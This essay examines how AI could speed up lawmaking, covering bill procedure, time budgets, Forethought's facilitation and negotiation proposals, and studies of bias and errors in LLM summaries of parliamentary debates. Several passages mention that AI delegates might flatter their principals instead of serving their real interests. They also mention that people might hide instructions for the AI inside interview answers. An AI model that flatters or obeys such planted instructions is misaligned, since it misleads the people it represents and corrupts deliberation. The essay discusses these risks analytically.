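# Using AI to speed up lawmaking and public deliberation without bypassing them

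## How laws are made, why it takes so long, and what AI could shorten

AI-assisted lawmaking is the use of AI systems in a legislature's work and in the public discussion around it. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can summarise, draft and answer questions. Several parliaments already run such tools. Brazil's Ulysses suite handles tasks from bill analysis to contact with citizens, and Italy's parliament has piloted an automatic check of amendments against constitutional and legal limits, according to De Vrieze in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*. The tools are meant to help with deliberation, in which people weigh reasons together before a decision and may change their minds.

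Much of the current interest comes from a worry that if AI makes the world change much faster, decisions that belong to parliaments may end up being made by presidents, companies or AI systems, because a parliament takes months or years over each one. AI might also help parliaments decide faster, but whether it can do so without losing the substance of the process depends on what parliaments use that time for.

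### The stages of a bill

A bill, or proposed law, usually begins with evidence. Lawmakers hear witnesses, read reports from agencies and researchers, and get letters from the people they represent. They need to know whether there is a problem, how large it is and who would pay for the remedy. Non-partisan lawyers called legislative counsel then turn lawmakers' ideas into legal text, looking for wording that courts can apply and that fits existing statutes. In the US House, these lawyers face a backlog of requests.

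A member of the US House of Representatives introduces a bill by giving it to the Clerk or dropping it into a box called the hopper. The Clerk gives it a number and the Speaker assigns it to a committee, as the Government Publishing Office's *How Laws Are Made* explains. Committees do most of the sifting of bills. Members usually start with a public hearing, where witnesses with different views discuss the bill's strengths and weaknesses. *The Legislative Process*, a House guide, describes committee action as the phase when a bill gets the most intense consideration and the public gets to be heard. After the hearings, committee members vote on amendments in a session called markup.

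If a majority agrees, the committee sends the bill back to the full House with a written report. The report shows, section by section, how the bill would change existing law, according to *Legislative Process*, a guide from the Office of Rep. Scalise. This is useful because most members do not sit on the committee, and a bill is hard to read on its own, since much of its text may be instructions to strike some words from an older statute and insert others.

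The bill still has to reach the floor, and the leaders of the majority party generally decide which bills do. Debate puts the reasons for and against the bill on the public record. Floor amendments, where the rules allow them, let members outside the committee try to change the text, and the vote shows who is responsible for the result. The Senate then has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto.

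Britain has a similar sequence under different names. According to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a bill goes through first reading (its formal introduction), second reading (a debate on the principle), committee, report and third reading in the House of Commons, and then the same stages in the House of Lords. The two Houses may pass amendments back and forth, a phase known as "ping-pong", before royal assent makes the bill law.

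Some of the time in this sequence is plain waiting, and the rules require it. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, in its 2017 edition, recommends two weekends between first and second reading, then fourteen days before committee stage. Long and complex bills wait another fourteen days before report stage, and every bill waits three sitting days before third reading. A long bill that keeps to all of this spends more than a month in one House with nobody debating it. The House can shorten the intervals, but its published business then carries a mark against the bill, so that everyone can see the departure. People use the gaps to read the text, consult those it would affect and write amendments. (Delay has other uses too, which are harder to put on a calendar.)

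So a bill's time goes on two rather different things. People work on text, and people meet, bargain and wait for one another.

### Technology speeds up and people do not

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the best-known argument that this will become a serious problem. Worldwide human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the efficiency of running AI models was improving about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5 times a year, which together could support 25 times as many AI workers each year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does a small share of it, but once AI's share rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress could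 plausibly happen in less than a decade.

To show what that would feel like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

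MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, though, that the acceleration would be asymmetric, because human thought, learning and conversation are hard to speed up and many institutions run on fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order and people would think ten times faster about each, so nothing would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second picture, in which the whole century's technological change happens at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the normal time. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it, so they would be more likely to make a serious mistake.

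A legislature can fall behind if technology speeds up more than lawmaking does, even if technology doesn't make a century of progress in a decade. That forecast is contestable, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields that depend on expensive experiments.

The picture also combines two different limits, the speed of human thought and the schedules of legislatures. Legislatures can change their own schedules in an afternoon, but they can't make human brains faster. AI could still save people time, since someone who spends eighty of the hundred minutes reading and twenty deciding could gain a great deal from a machine that does most of the reading. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that AI advisers might help significantly, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck.

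### The pacing problem

Scholars were discussing the gap between the speed of technical change and the speed at which institutions respond long before anyone tried to quantify an intelligence explosion. The legal scholar Gary Marchant coined the term "pacing problem" for it. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) adopts the usual account, in which technology often advances exponentially while institutions adapt linearly, so the gap keeps growing. This account is illustrative, since there is no common scale for measuring statutes and computer chips. For the causes, the essay draws on Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute think tank: innovation itself accelerates, the public adopts new products more eagerly, and governments lose the ability to adapt.

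In 2019, Marci Harris, who co-wrote the essay and cofounded the POPVOX Foundation, which works on modernising legislatures, divided the problem into three parts. De Vrieze, of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments, applies the same division to legislatures generally.

The most familiar form lies between technology and parliament. New products settle into daily life before lawmakers have agreed on any rules for them.

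Another lies between the executive (the president or prime minister and the departments under them) and parliament. Executives often adopt AI early, for public services, policy design or enforcement, and legislatures then struggle to scrutinise systems they neither own nor understand. De Vrieze worries that this lag reinforces the dominance executives already have.

The tools that members of parliament and parliamentary staff use also lag behind modern ones. In a 2024 Inter-Parliamentary Union survey cited by De Vrieze, more than 70% of parliaments published legislative information online, but fewer than half said their data systems worked together well enough for advanced analysis.

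AI tools for legislatures act directly on the gap inside parliament, which contributes to the other two. The Brennan Center describes an advertisement for software that could supposedly read the annual US defence bill, over 2,500 pages long, and find whatever mattered to each of a lobbyist's clients in seconds. Congressional staff at the time were searching the same document for keywords. One former aide recalled that after leaders announced a vote, there was often only time to look up the bill's topic on Google. A legislature in that position depends on whoever has read the text, who may well be a lobbyist or the department that wrote it.

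### A current case: frontier AI bills in Congress

Congress's work on AI illustrates the lag well, partly because some of it has been quick. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on AI regulation. Its most disputed feature was a three-year preemption of state laws, meaning that federal law would override them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report safety incidents and the larger developers to undergo independent audits. Representative Scott Peters, one of the cosponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft (Office of Rep. Jay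 Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a post from Canary, a group that prepares comments on such bills for their sponsors, compares the two texts and shows that the revision was substantive. The deadline for reporting a serious incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and the new text closed a loophole that would have let a company with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. But the new text dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, and it still did not say what happens to the override of state laws if a court strikes down the federal duties. The post treats the revision as proof that sponsors read what people send them. That is plausible, and Peters's remark supports it. However, Canary's own published complaint about the loophole came at most two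 days before the bill and could hardly have prompted the fix.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) thought it fair to ask whether Congress was asleep at the wheel. By October, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

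Two more federal proposals followed. On 19 November three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act and said they were still seeking advice on its text from experts and the relevant committees (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

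That left three serious bills pending on 4 December 2026, and no federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if the president had signed it on 4 December, they would have begun in June 2028, two years after the first draft of the FRONTIER Act. Any of the three bills that has not passed will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

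Writing and reading took some of those six months, but the sponsors produced a substantial revision in seven weeks. The eleven bills that had cleared committee were waiting for the majority's leaders to give them floor time. The dispute over state laws required bargaining. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. Even an AI system that drafted perfect text in a minute would have left most of these delays in place.

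### Accelerating and bypassing

Accelerating deliberation means doing its steps faster while the same people still understand a proposal, contest it and decide on it. Bypassing deliberation also produces a decision sooner, but it does so by leaving those people out or reducing their consent to a formality.

The Comparative Print Suite, which the US House adopted in 2022, is a modest example of accelerating lawmaking. According to the Brennan Center, it uses language software to show how a bill would change current law and how two versions of a bill differ. Staff could work this out by hand with the bill and the statute side by side. The software does that tedious comparison, and members still read the result, argue about it and vote.

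An example of bypassing comes from the same week as the three bills. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has set 31 December 2026 as the date by which frontier developers must hire external safety auditors. Independent audits are one of the FRONTIER Act's main requirements, and Congress has not voted on it. The executive has therefore settled, for the moment, a question that Congress was still deciding, and companies will have hired their auditors before any member votes on whether they should. This is a concern even if the auditors are an excellent idea, and even though executives routinely, and acceptably, make rules under powers that legislatures have given them.

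A bypass that reduces consent is harder to spot, because lawmakers can still go through every stage of the procedure. For example, a committee might vote on an AI summary an hour after it arrives, before anyone has had time to check it.

### A budget of 100 days

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much time AI could save just by speeding up work. Suppose a bill takes 100 working days. Reading, drafting and analysis take 40, and human process takes the other 60: 20 days of notice and waiting, 15 of hearings, 15 of bargaining and amendment, and 10 of debate and votes. Suppose also that the steps follow one another and that AI speeds up only the reading, drafting and analysis.

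If AI makes that work *s* times faster, the bill takes 60 + 40/*s* days.

| Speed-up of reading, drafting and analysis | Days for that work | Days of human process | Total days | Whole process faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1.00 times |
| Twofold | 20 | 60 | 80 | 1.25 times |
| Tenfold | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 times |
| Hundredfold | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 | 1.66 times |
| Instant | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.67 times |

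Doing the work on text ten times faster saves a worthwhile 36 days, but it makes the whole process only 1.56 times faster. Making that work instant would save four more days. This is an example of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

Any larger gain has to come out of the 60 days of notice, hearings, bargaining and debate. Even if AI did the text work instantly, a legislature would have to cut 10 of those days to halve the total to 50. To match a world that moves ten times faster, it would have to finish in 10 days. With the text work taking 4, that leaves 6 days for everything people now do in 60. A legislature could announce that cut from 60 days to 6 tomorrow, without AI, but legislators would have a tenth of their former time to hear witnesses and change their minds.

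These assumptions are open to doubt, and they do not all err in the same direction. A tenfold speedup may be too optimistic, because somebody has to check the AI's output. If 10 of the 40 days are checking that a person must do, a tenfold speedup on the other 30 brings the total to 73 days, which makes the whole process only 1.37 times faster. The Brennan Center cites a 2023 Harvard Business School study in which consultants using GPT-4, then a leading model, finished tasks about 25% more quickly. Cutting the 40 days by a quarter would save 10 days. Models have improved enormously since then, so that figure is best read as a minimum.

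The 40 days could also grow, because lobbyists and campaigners have the same tools. Processing text ten times faster saves no time if there is ten times as much of it. Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio, two scholars quoted by the Brennan Center, warned in 2023 of an arms race in which machines write comments to government agencies and other machines read them.

The budget is too pessimistic in one respect. In practice the steps overlap, and part of a notice period exists so that people can read the bill. If good tools let members, journalists and affected groups understand a text in two days instead of ten, a legislature could cut some of the 20 days of waiting without defeating their purpose. It is hard to say how much, because reading is not the only thing that takes time. For example, a summary would not help a trade union consult its branches any faster.

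The budget also leaves out time spent in queues. If a bill waits three months for floor time, shortening the 40 days won't shorten that wait. Judging by the summer's eleven House bills, the wait for floor time may often be the longest.

### Fast facilitation

Some researchers want to use AI in the human steps too, since the large gains are there. The most developed proposal is "fast facilitation", one of six technologies in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, produced the sketches as part of *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series on AI tools that might help people reason and coordinate while AI advances.

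The process would work roughly like this. An AI system gathers written background on the decision, then interviews between 3 and 300 people briefly, privately and at times that suit them. It uses the interviews to map the main considerations and where people agree and disagree, and adds research where facts are missing. It also identifies who is most likely to know something that would change the map. The key parties comment on a short version. The system then proposes a statement or next step, people approve it or complain, and the system tries again, with more rounds for more important decisions.

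The time saving comes from running conversations in parallel. If fifty people take turns speaking for ten minutes each, the meeting lasts over eight hours, whereas fifty simultaneous ten-minute interviews take ten minutes in total. In the invented time budget, if text work were ten times faster and facilitation cut bargaining from 15 days to 5, the total would fall to 54 days.

Members no longer listen to each other in this process. Deliberation, as defined above, is something people do together, and a member who has read a fair map of colleagues' views has not had to answer any of them in person. The map may be good enough, or even better than eight hours of speeches, or it may only show where a majority already is. Experiments are needed to find out. The upper limit of 300 people would also cover any committee and the US Senate, but not the House, which has 435 members. And private interviews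 are a poor fit for hearings whose value lies partly in the public record.

Forethought thinks the technology is fairly feasible, citing the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements a group might jointly accept, and the progress of LLMs since then. It is less sure that current models can accurately map any live debate. It also says the tool has to beat methods that use less AI and withstand people who lie to it or hide instructions to the AI in their answers. Forethought suggests transparency so that others can look for such abuse. That may be hard to reconcile with confidential interviews.

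Another of the six, automated negotiation, would go further into the bargaining stage. Each party has an AI delegate that learns what its principal wants, and a neutral mediating system looks for a deal between the delegates. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's real interests when flattery is easier. Mathematical results also imply that a party will sometimes benefit from misstating its position to the mediator. For now, Forethought recommends practising on things like the office thermostat.

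Forethought also warns of harms that could arise if the tools work well. Tools that help people coordinate will also help them coordinate for bad ends, and confidential ones could be used for price-fixing, crime rings and even coup plots. AI companies might use them to collude against everyone else. People might also grow more selfish if automated deals replace the social ties that now reward decent behaviour. The phrase "defense-favoured" in the title reflects Forethought's aim of advancing only carefully chosen versions, though it admits that it does not yet know which those are and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. One of the first projects it suggests is a system that only prepares meetings, by writing the agenda and listing the points that people need to discuss live. This limited role is partly meant to ease the worry about handing decisions to an AI.

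## Summarising hearings and debates

Canada's parliament has 46 standing committees, which typically meet twice a week. Staff in federal departments follow the meetings and must send senior officials a summary within three hours of each meeting's end. Together the committees generate more than 90 reports a week. According to an internal memo quoted in *Federal departments test AI tool to help monitor what Parliament is doing* (Hemmadi, 2025), the deadline regularly forces people to work overtime.

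Canada's innovation department, ISED, built a tool called ParlBrief to help. It transcribes a meeting and drafts a summary. Officials use both to write the report, which a manager reviews. The memo estimated that ParlBrief would cut the time for each report by an hour, or about a third, and save staff 520 hours a year. That works out to 520 reports a year. All 46 committees together hold that many meetings in less than six weeks, so the estimate presumably covers only one department's share. It was also a forecast, made in February 2025, before testing began in May.

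The tool saves time for the executive. A committee still sits for just as long, but the departments it oversees learn sooner what it discussed. A parliament could use the same kind of tool, with the same steps, for its own members.

### From recording to summary

A ParlBrief user pastes in a link to a meeting and gets a transcript and summary about 15 minutes later, according to *The ParlBrief Transcription Tool, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* (2026), a video from CSPS, the Canadian government's school for public servants. The software extracts the audio, converts it to text, matches each stretch of speech to a speaker, corrects the transcript and writes the summary.

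In the 2025 version, OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper transcribed the discussion, Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere summarised it, and the French model Mistral Large rated its tone. ISED designed the tool so that models could be swapped easily, and the later video describes OpenAI models similar to ChatGPT.

If a transcript puts a witness's words under the wrong name, even a perfect summariser will repeat the error. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) show in *OSynth* how hard it can be to match words to speakers. They work for Otter.ai, which sells meeting-notes software. They generated 570 hours of artificial meetings at 160 imaginary organisations, so that they knew exactly who had said what. They then tested one system built on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5, and one built on Google's Gemini 3 models. Given only the audio, the OpenAI system scored 0.22 out of 1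 for keeping speakers' identities consistent from meeting to meeting, and the Gemini system scored 0.27. Adding voice samples, slides and emails raised the scores to 0.48 and 0.35 respectively.

Speakers should be easier to identify in committee hearings than in office meetings, because the chair usually calls on people by name and the committee has a list of its witnesses. Committees should give the software that list, along with voice samples of the regular members.

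Kelly Fletcher, the ISED official who presents the video, considers ParlBrief's transcripts and summaries generally quite accurate. But the tool makes spelling mistakes, repeats itself and misses important details in complex motions. The missing details seem the most serious problem, since the committee decides on motions. Summaries came only in English, although Canada has two official languages. The department had no date for a wider release.

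The last step is to check the summary against the transcript. ParlBrief's testers did this by comparing AI summaries of old meetings with human-written ones. Comparing them this way is slow, so researchers use automatic scores to test thousands of summaries.

### Why common scores miss a reversed position

Two scores are especially common. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with the original. BERTScore uses a language model to match each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other, so it gives some credit for paraphrase.

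*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, by Cunningham, Cross and Greene of University College Dublin (2025), uses a toy debate to show what both scores overlook. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The researchers scored a faithful summary, one that swaps John's and Paul's opinions, one that omits Ringo, and one that is accurate but uses different words.

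| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John and Paul swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo missing | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard scores rank the paraphrase last, below a summary that swaps the opinions of John and Paul, two of the three speakers. The swap keeps nearly all the original words, so they still match. Both scores are based on comparing two texts, and neither measures whether each opinion is attributed to the right speaker.

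The last column shows the remedy. A second AI model receives the summary and a speaker's name, and writes down everything the summary attributes to that person. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech, and the summary's score is the average over all speakers. If the summary never mentions Ringo, his reconstruction is empty and scores zero. If it gives him Paul's view, the reconstruction matches his speech poorly.

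The method depends on the second model extracting the right material, so Cunningham and colleagues asked three experts to check its work for 30 speakers. The experts judged 96% of the extractions accurate. Three other models doing the same job gave similar scores. BERTScore is still weak at handling paraphrase, as it scores the accurate paraphrase only 0.06 higher than the swapped version. A single low score could therefore reflect different wording rather than a mistake. The method works better for comparing groups of speakers across many summaries, where differences in wording should mostly even out.

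### The European Parliament study

Cunningham and colleagues applied this test to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They wanted to compare summaries made from the English translation with those made from the original languages, and they chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models wrote the summaries: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small models that anyone can download, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

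Each model used four methods. In the flat method, it read the whole debate and summarised it in one go. The prompted method added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. The other two methods were hierarchical, meaning they built the summary in stages. In the one-level method, the model first summarised each speech on a fixed template (headline, issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations) and then combined these into a summary of the debate. The two-level method added a step before the final summary. The model separately summarised all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, then merged the four results. Five models, four methods, 50 debates and two versions of each transcript produced 2,000 summaries.

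The main question was whether the summaries showed inclusion bias, a tendency to leave out some speakers or groups more than others. To measure the effect of speaking order, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores. If *x* is a speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end, the curve for Claude Sonnet 4's flat summaries is

logit(score) = −0.174 − 4.410*x* + 3.311*x*²

where the logit is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. For someone in the middle, *x* is 0.5 and the right-hand side is about −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. For the first speaker it corresponds to 0.46. Doing the same conversion for every model and method gives these predicted scores for the first, middle and last speaker:

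| Model | Flat | Prompted | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.32 / 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.11 / 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
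| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

In the flat summaries, the Claude models favoured people who spoke early, and the two small models favoured people who spoke late. All four covered speakers in the middle poorly, and the small models often left them out completely. GPT-5 covered early, middle and late speakers much more evenly.

Asking the models to give speakers equal attention did not reduce the order effect in any of them. With GPT-5, it lowered scores by roughly a third at every position in the speaking order. The reason is unclear, but the model may have given each speaker one bland sentence.

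Two-level summaries made scores more even across speaking positions for all five models. Part of the improvement came from lower scores for the opening speakers in the Claude and GPT-5 summaries. Cunningham and colleagues credit hierarchical summaries in general, but their coefficients show that the one-level version helped the Claude models little and made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favour the last speakers far more than before. That may be because a one-level summary still ends with the model reading a long list in speaking order.

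Building summaries in stages uses more computing. A debate of 25 speeches, about the average here, takes 30 requests to a model instead of one. But 25 of the 30 can run at the same time, so the method should fit easily within a three-hour deadline.

### Language and party

The Claude summaries represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and building the summaries hierarchically brought no clear benefit, with a partial exception for Haiku 4.5. The small models represented speakers in the middle of a debate so poorly that no language gap was visible. In every model, a speaker's position in the debate had a larger effect than their language.

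Surprisingly, the language penalty persisted about as much when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect the translations are a cause, because the Parliament often translated a speech into a more common language first and then into English. Their measuring tool may also contribute, since it compares each speech in its original language with an English reconstruction, which is less reliable for languages with little text online. They also had few speeches in those languages. The penalty may therefore be partly an artefact, but a parliament with many languages would be unwise to assume so.

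The party gap is politically more awkward. After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than the others. Phi-4's hierarchical summaries had the same tilt, but its flat ones omitted too many people from every party for a difference to show.

The score splits into recall, which measures how much of a speech reaches the summary, and precision, which measures how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker has support in the speech. The left-of-centre parties' advantage was mainly in recall. The summaries mostly left out more of what the other parties said, rather than attributing to them things they had not said.

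The analysis adjusts for when people spoke but not for how long they spoke or how concrete they were, so it doesn't prove that the models have political leanings. A speech full of specific proposals may be easier for a model to summarise than one about sovereignty. Whatever the cause, the omission probably matters just as much to the member whose argument is left out.

Omission can also change how much support a proposal seems to have. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measured this by giving each provision under debate a strength between 0 and 1. A provision starts at 0.5, and arguments for it raise the number while arguments against it lower it. Suppose each side has three arguments, each with a strength of 0.2. Each side's arguments combine to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, so the two sides cancel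 out and the provision stays at 0.5. If a summary keeps all three supporting arguments but only one opposing argument, the provision's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) ≈ 0.64, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

In one real debate, a provision on continuing a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47, meaning the arguments were almost evenly balanced. Claude Haiku's summary of the debate raised the strength to 0.89, with three arguments in favour and one against. Claude Sonnet's summary kept many more of the objections and gave a strength of 0.54. Despite this difference, both summaries had a BERTScore of 0.84.

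The follow-up tested summaries of only two debates and used a model to label which arguments support or attack others. The model's labels matched those of human coders 68% of the time, and the coders agreed with each other only 77% of the time. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable, but anyone can see the missing objections by reading the two texts.

### Tests on newer models

All five models in the Dublin study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at using the middle of a long text. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model. Earlier research had found drops of more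 than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Results varied even less with position when models reasoned at length before answering.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors more aggressively. Its system, built at Microsoft, wrote questions a meeting participant might naturally ask, noted which kinds produced bad answers and wrote more of those. The grader saw only the transcript, the question and the answer. Over eight parliamentary sessions, GPT-5.2-chat gave faulty answers to 3.4% of the questions, compared with 9.5% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. About 41% of GPT-5.2-chat's faults were severe, so roughly one question in 70 produced a severe fault. Ordinary use should produce fewer faults, since on a sample of transcripts the targeted search found about two and a half times as many as random questioning.

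The models made the kinds of error found in bad minutes. Across all the models and meetings, 27% of the errors were paraphrases more confident than the original, 17% were quantities that the transcript did not support, and 16% were statements attributed to the wrong speaker. For example, "most witnesses agreed" could overstate how firmly witnesses agreed, give an unsupported quantity, and attribute a view to witnesses who did not express it.

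These results are encouraging, but both tests used questions that indicated what to look for. Neither measured how well a model selects what matters when it writes a summary, and a reader who has never heard of witness 11 won't ask about her. The Dublin findings on language and party therefore still need repeating on current models. In the meantime, a cautious committee could ask a model about every witness by name, as a variant of the first stage of a hierarchical summary, and build the summary from the answers.

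### A check on 20 witnesses

A committee can test its own summaries without a research team. Suppose it holds a hearing on a bill to license short-term rentals, with ten witnesses in favour and ten against. A staff member works through the committee's witness list rather than the summary, so that anyone the summary omits is still checked. For each witness, the staff member reads the transcript and writes one line with the person's position and main reason before looking at the summary. They then mark the summary's account of that person as correct, missing or misstated.

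| | Correct | Missing | Misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten supporters | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten opponents | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| All 20 witnesses | 14 | 4 | 2 |

The summary correctly represents 70% of the witnesses overall, but 90% of the supporters and only 50% of the opponents. One of the two misstated opponents said she could accept a licence if it were free, and the summary lists her as a supporter. The other predicted that a third of hosts would give up, and the summary says all of them would. A reader would count ten witnesses for the bill and six against, although the hearing was evenly split.

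The pattern could be due to chance. If six errors fell on the 20 witnesses at random, one side or the other would get at least five about 14% of the time. The committee should still correct this summary, because these witnesses have lost their say whatever the cause. It should also keep the tallies and add them up over many hearings to find out whether the tool itself is biased.

It should also tally errors by language and by place in the running order. If four of the five opponents affected by errors sat on the middle of three panels, the cause may be the order effect rather than politics, and a two-level summary might fix it. Committees often group witnesses by viewpoint, so poor handling of the middle of a text can easily produce a one-sided summary.

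At three minutes a witness, the check takes an hour, exactly the hour that ParlBrief should save. A model could do the looking up, as in the Dublin study, and leave a person to compare 20 pairs of short texts. Or the committee could send each witness the sentences about them and ask for corrections within the hour, which spreads the work over 20 people who care about the answer. (None of this would work for thousands of public comments, which software has to sort by the points people make.)

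### Replacing the transcript or linking to it

A committee also has to decide whether the summary will replace the transcript or link every claim to the transcript passage it is based on. If it replaces the transcript, readers have no practical way to notice an error, and the mistake about the free licence will be repeated in briefings, speeches and news reports.

*Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes a working system that summarises debates in the Italian Chamber of Deputies, which had produced more than 40,000 speeches in its current term by February 2026. When a user asks where the parliamentary groups stand on a topic, the system searches the speeches and writes a section on each of the ten groups. It reports when it finds nothing for a group. For every quotation, the language model inserts only a marker with the passage's location, and ordinary software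 copies the words from the official record.

On 15 topics, every quotation from the Italian system matched the record exactly. About 5% of quotations from the comparison system, Google's NotebookLM, did not match, even though it ran on a newer and stronger model. Six experts who didn't know which system was which were about equally satisfied with both (4.24 and 4.27 out of 5). They tended to prefer NotebookLM's prose and the Italian system's sources, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

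A summary can mislead even if every quotation in it is exact. The Italian system presents each group's view mainly through one member. It picks that member with a formula that includes committee seats, profession, education and past speeches on the subject, so a dissenter who scores low on these measures may never appear.

Links from the summary to the transcript have the same limitation. They help readers catch misstatements but not omissions, because a witness left out of the summary has no sentence to click on. A linked summary therefore also needs a list of everyone who spoke, with a link to each person's testimony and a note beside each name the summary leaves out. Few lawmakers may open the list, but a journalist, an opponent of the bill or an omitted witness would need only a minute to see who is missing.

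## Drafting bills and amendments

In 2023 Ted Lieu, a member of the US House, had ChatGPT generate a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI, and called it the first federal legislation written by AI. This was unusual then, but McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* found that the practice has since become more common and that companies now build tools for it. A model can turn an idea into something that looks like a bill in a minute or two. How much time this saves a legislature depends on how much of a drafter's work is writing.

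### What a drafter does besides writing

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, worked. Members of Congress might first agree on a policy in outline. Hussey then grilled their staff about the choices they had made, the consequences and the alternatives. Hussey and a colleague wrote statutory language only after that. This order broke down in the mid-1990s, when the House's tax committee began to require statutory text before it would mark up a bill.

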